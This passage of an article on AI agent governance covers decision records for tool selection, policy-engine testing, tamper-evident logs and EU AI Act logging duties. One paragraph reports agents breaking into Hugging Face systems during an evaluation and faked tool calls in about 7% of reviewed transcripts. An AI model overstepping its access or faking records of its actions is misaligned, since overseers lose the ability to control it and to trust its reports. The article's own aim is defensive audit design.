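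The record also needs one value for a check that lacked an attribute and another for a check that the engine skipped. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) warn against treating a skipped check as harmless. A GitHub project can require checks before anyone merges a change, but a check with the status "skipped" satisfies that requirement. They therefore want a check on an agent's records to fail, rather than be skipped, when the records are missing.

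### Brain API and the Gatekeeper policies

*Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) tested decision records with a working prototype. The prototype takes a goal, such as preparing a regulatory report, and a set of tools that could achieve it. It removes the tools that policy forbids, selects the highest-ranked of the rest, and stores a "decision artifact". Chernov defines this artifact as containing the request, the policy versions, the circumstances, all the candidates, the chosen plan, the rejected alternatives with reasons, and the grounds for the choice.

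A decision record is of little use if the engine that produced it applies the policies incorrectly, so Chernov tested the engine first. He used policies and correct answers written by other people, because someone who writes both can easily overlook the same problem in each. His main source was the Gatekeeper library, which has 49 policies that determine which programs Kubernetes accepts. Kubernetes is a system that runs programs across many machines. The library also has 180 sample objects, each with the verdict the policy should give.

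Chernov's original rule language could express only 3 of the 49 policies, because each rule compared one field with one value and most of the policies apply to every item in a collection. A typical policy requires every container in a program to come from an approved source. After he added rules about "all" or "any" items and a few other comparisons, the language could express 28 policies. The other 21 need features such as counting, sums or more complex text patterns.

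In the first run, the prototype agreed with 37 of 42 verdicts. All five errors involved exemptions. For example, a policy may forbid containers with special privileges unless the container is on a list of exceptions, and the language couldn't tie both conditions to one container. After Chernov added a way to do this, the prototype agreed on all 42 cases (19 approvals and 23 refusals). An engine that approved everything would have agreed on 45% of them.

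The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because Chernov corrected the language after seeing which of these cases it got wrong and left out nine cases that needed features it still lacked. The first run is more informative because it revealed a fault he hadn't noticed when designing the language.

### The default-allow error

Chernov then tried published example policies in Cedar, which uses default deny, meaning it refuses any request that no rule permits. His prototype permitted everything that no rule refused. Its permit rules therefore had no effect, and a Cedar policy with only permit rules would have let every request through. The Gatekeeper policies couldn't have exposed this error because they also allow whatever no rule refuses.

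With default deny in place, Chernov sent 81 requests to both his prototype and Cedar's own software, using an example about access to a streaming service. They agreed on 78. The prototype refused all 71 requests that Cedar refused and permitted 7 of the 10 that Cedar permitted. It refused the other three, which involved time-dependent rules that Chernov couldn't express. An engine that refused everything would have agreed with Cedar on 71 of the 81 requests, or 88%, so the seven correct approvals are the more meaningful result.

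His language covered only 8 of the 35 conditions in the Cedar examples. The most common obstacle was that it can't compare an attribute of one thing with an attribute of another. For instance, it couldn't express a rule that lets a support assistant read only tickets from the assistant's own region.

### Six audit questions

Chernov tested the records by comparing them with an admission log, which contains the verdict on one proposed object and the reason for any refusal. He asked which of six questions an auditor could answer from each record alone.

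| Question | Decision artifact | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Was the request admitted? | Yes | Yes |
| Which tool or service handled it? | Yes | No |
| What else did the system consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each rejected alternative? | Yes | Yes |
| Was a compliant alternative available? | Yes | No |
| Can someone re-derive and check the decision? | Yes | No |

Chernov chose the questions himself, and they suit his design. Only two of the six can be answered from the log, because it covers one proposal at a time and never contains alternatives. No human auditors took part. Chernov lists as future work a study of whether practitioners can use the records.

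The questions about alternatives do matter for tools. Suppose the HR agent calls `summarise_us` and the gateway refuses. A log of the refusal includes the reason but doesn't show that `summarise_eu` passed every check. An administrator who read only the log might grant an unnecessary exception.

For the last question, Chernov re-derived ten decisions from their records, and all ten matched. Each decision was a choice between one candidate that complied with a policy and one that didn't. The re-derivation took the recorded policy results as given and selected the highest-ranked candidate that had passed. An auditor can therefore verify only that the choice follows from the recorded results. Chernov's conclusion that an auditor can verify a decision without the engine, the policies or the original inputs is too strong, because if the engine had wrongly recorded a pass, the re-derivation would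 have confirmed the wrong choice.

The prototype answered all six questions even though its records were incomplete by Chernov's own definition. They omitted circumstances, such as the user's attributes, and included policy versions only in the text of refusals. An auditor could not have learned from them what role the user had at the time.

The test also can't show how useful the ten extra results in the HR example are. Each of the ten decisions tested two objects against the same policy, so the shorter record couldn't have omitted a second policy's failure. Chernov's sample artifact gives one reason for each rejected candidate, which is enough to answer his fourth question. By that standard, the 22-result record would do as well as the 32-result one. A better test would give each auditor one of the two types of record, ask them to predict the effect of a rule change, and count their mistakes.

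### A faithful record of a wrong label

A complete record can't expose a false label, such as an EU location for `summarise_us`, because it would show four passes. Chernov describes a deliberate case, in which an attacker who can edit the list of tools gives a malicious tool a high trust level. He suggests restricting who can edit the list and having someone verify the labels independently.

The record is more useful after somebody discovers the error. The company can search for every request in which the engine relied on the false label and find out whose data went to Virginia. A call log would show which calls used the tool, but not whether the engine approved them because of the label or because the policy was different then. Kainan and Hershman want their records to support this kind of search, so that an investigator can start with the name of a compromised tool and find the sessions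 that used it and their results. If the record names the source of each attribute, the company can also check other labels from the same source.

### Hashes, signatures and missing records

Someone who has broken a rule may want to change the record. A common protection is a hash, a short value that software computes from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. Each record can include the hash of the one before it:

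$$h_i = H(r_i \,\|\, h_{i-1}),$$

where $r_i$ is the content of record $i$, $h_i$ its hash, and $H$ the hash function, which here takes the new record joined to the previous hash. Changing an old record then changes every later hash. Someone who controls the whole store could recompute them all, so the company should regularly place a hash with an outside service, a step known as anchoring.

*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) sets out what such measures can and can't establish. The model is conceptual, and the paper reports no tests.

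| Measure | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The record matches the version that the company hashed | Whether its contents are true |
| Outside anchor | The record existed by a certain time | Exactly when the event took place |
| Signature | A particular key signed the record | Whether the signer was honest |
| Reference to the previous record | The order that the records claim | Whether other events happened in parallel |
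| Recorded approval | The record contains an approval under a particular policy | Whether the approver understood the consequences |

None of these measures helps if nobody creates the record in the first place. Brömme proposes a simple measure of coverage,

$$C = \frac{M}{N_{\text{expected}}},$$

where $N_{\text{expected}}$ is the number of events that should have a record and $M$ is the number that do. If the host software requested 200 tool lists and the company has decision records for 196, coverage is 0.98. The expected number has to come from a separate source. If the company counted the records themselves, coverage would always be 1, however many were missing.

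The agent shouldn't write the record of its own permissions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review that found faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. They therefore keep the log store and the signing key where the agent's tools can't reach them. For a tool list, the policy engine or gateway can write the record, since it makes or enforces the decision.

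### Sensitive content and volume

Decision records can create a privacy problem. Logging the full arguments of the HR agent's search for leave rules on cancer treatment would copy the employee's name and diagnosis into another database. If an American company hosts that database, the jurisdiction check has to cover that company as a recipient too.

A record of the tool list needs much less. The four checks use attributes of the user, the agent, the task and the tools, so the record can identify the request by a number and omit its text. For calls, the company can store a hash of the arguments, but an ordinary hash doesn't hide a short value such as an employee number, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match. A hash that also depends on a key prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

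Brömme notes that capturing more makes it easier to reconstruct events but creates problems with retention and deletion. Kainan and Hershman separate the detailed logs from a signed summary that contains the logs' hashes. A company that has to delete a log can keep the summary, which still shows that the log existed. The summary still contains some personal data, because it identifies the responsible person and any reviewers by login or email address.

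The log can also grow quickly. Running four checks on each of 100 tools produces 400 results per tool list. If an agent receives a new list at each of six steps, a task produces 2,400 results, and 1,000 tasks produce 2.4 million. Many of these results are repeats, so the engine can store each distinct set once and refer to it in each record. For example, two HR officers with the same role get identical results if the task, agent, policy and tool attributes are also the same.

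Brömme reduces the volume of records by making some mandatory, such as those for approvals, policy exceptions and calls to privileged tools, and capturing others according to risk. He also suggests anchoring records in batches, each under a single hash. This takes fewer resources than anchoring each record immediately, but it gives an attacker more time to alter a record before it is anchored.

### Records that nobody reads

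Even a complete and authentic record is useless if nobody checks it. One remedy is to have software check every record and people review a sample. Brömme uses an AI agent for the software check, which compares records with the policy. The agent's findings can be wrong, so he wants separate signing keys for them, a record of the model and instructions the agent used, and regular human checks against the underlying records.

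A random sample of records will usually catch common errors but miss rare ones. If 1% of records contain an error that a reviewer would recognise, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If one record in 10,000 contains such an error, the chance is about 3%. A company should therefore also review the riskiest cases directly, such as those where a tool ran although no rule applied. Reviewers of `summarise_us` would also have to compare its label with the contract, since the record alone would look correct.

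Kainan and Hershman automate some of the reading. Before new code goes into use, a gate checks the record's signature, confirms that the logs match their hashes and compares fields such as the model's name with the company's rules. It blocks the code if the record is missing or fails a check. A payment server could similarly refuse any call without a valid decision record. Both work at the software company JFrog and present a design with illustrative examples but no results from real use.

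### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 12* gives the official text of the AI Act's logging duty, which requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when a system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, monitoring it after it goes on the market, and helping the organisation that uses it monitor its operation.

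The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, it doesn't mention rejected tools, policy versions or the results of individual checks. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* likewise finds no specific guidance in the Act on what data to record.

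The bank's lending agent could therefore probably meet much of the duty with a good call log. If the agent used a tool that should never have been on its list, the log would show the call, but the bank would need the attributes and match results to find out why the engine had permitted it. Some of this detail is arguably relevant to identifying risks, but the Act leaves the question open. The amended Act provides for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which may settle it.

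Kainan and Hershman quote Article 14, which separately requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Both that organisation and the provider must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

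These duties don't apply yet. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for all the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including the lending agent's. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, the amending regulation sets the date at 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

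A decision record can contribute to oversight during use if the software shows the relevant part to the responsible person in time. Before someone approves a payment, for instance, the screen could show the payment tool's risk class, the result of the role check and any check for which no rule applied. A record that an auditor reads a month later doesn't provide this oversight.
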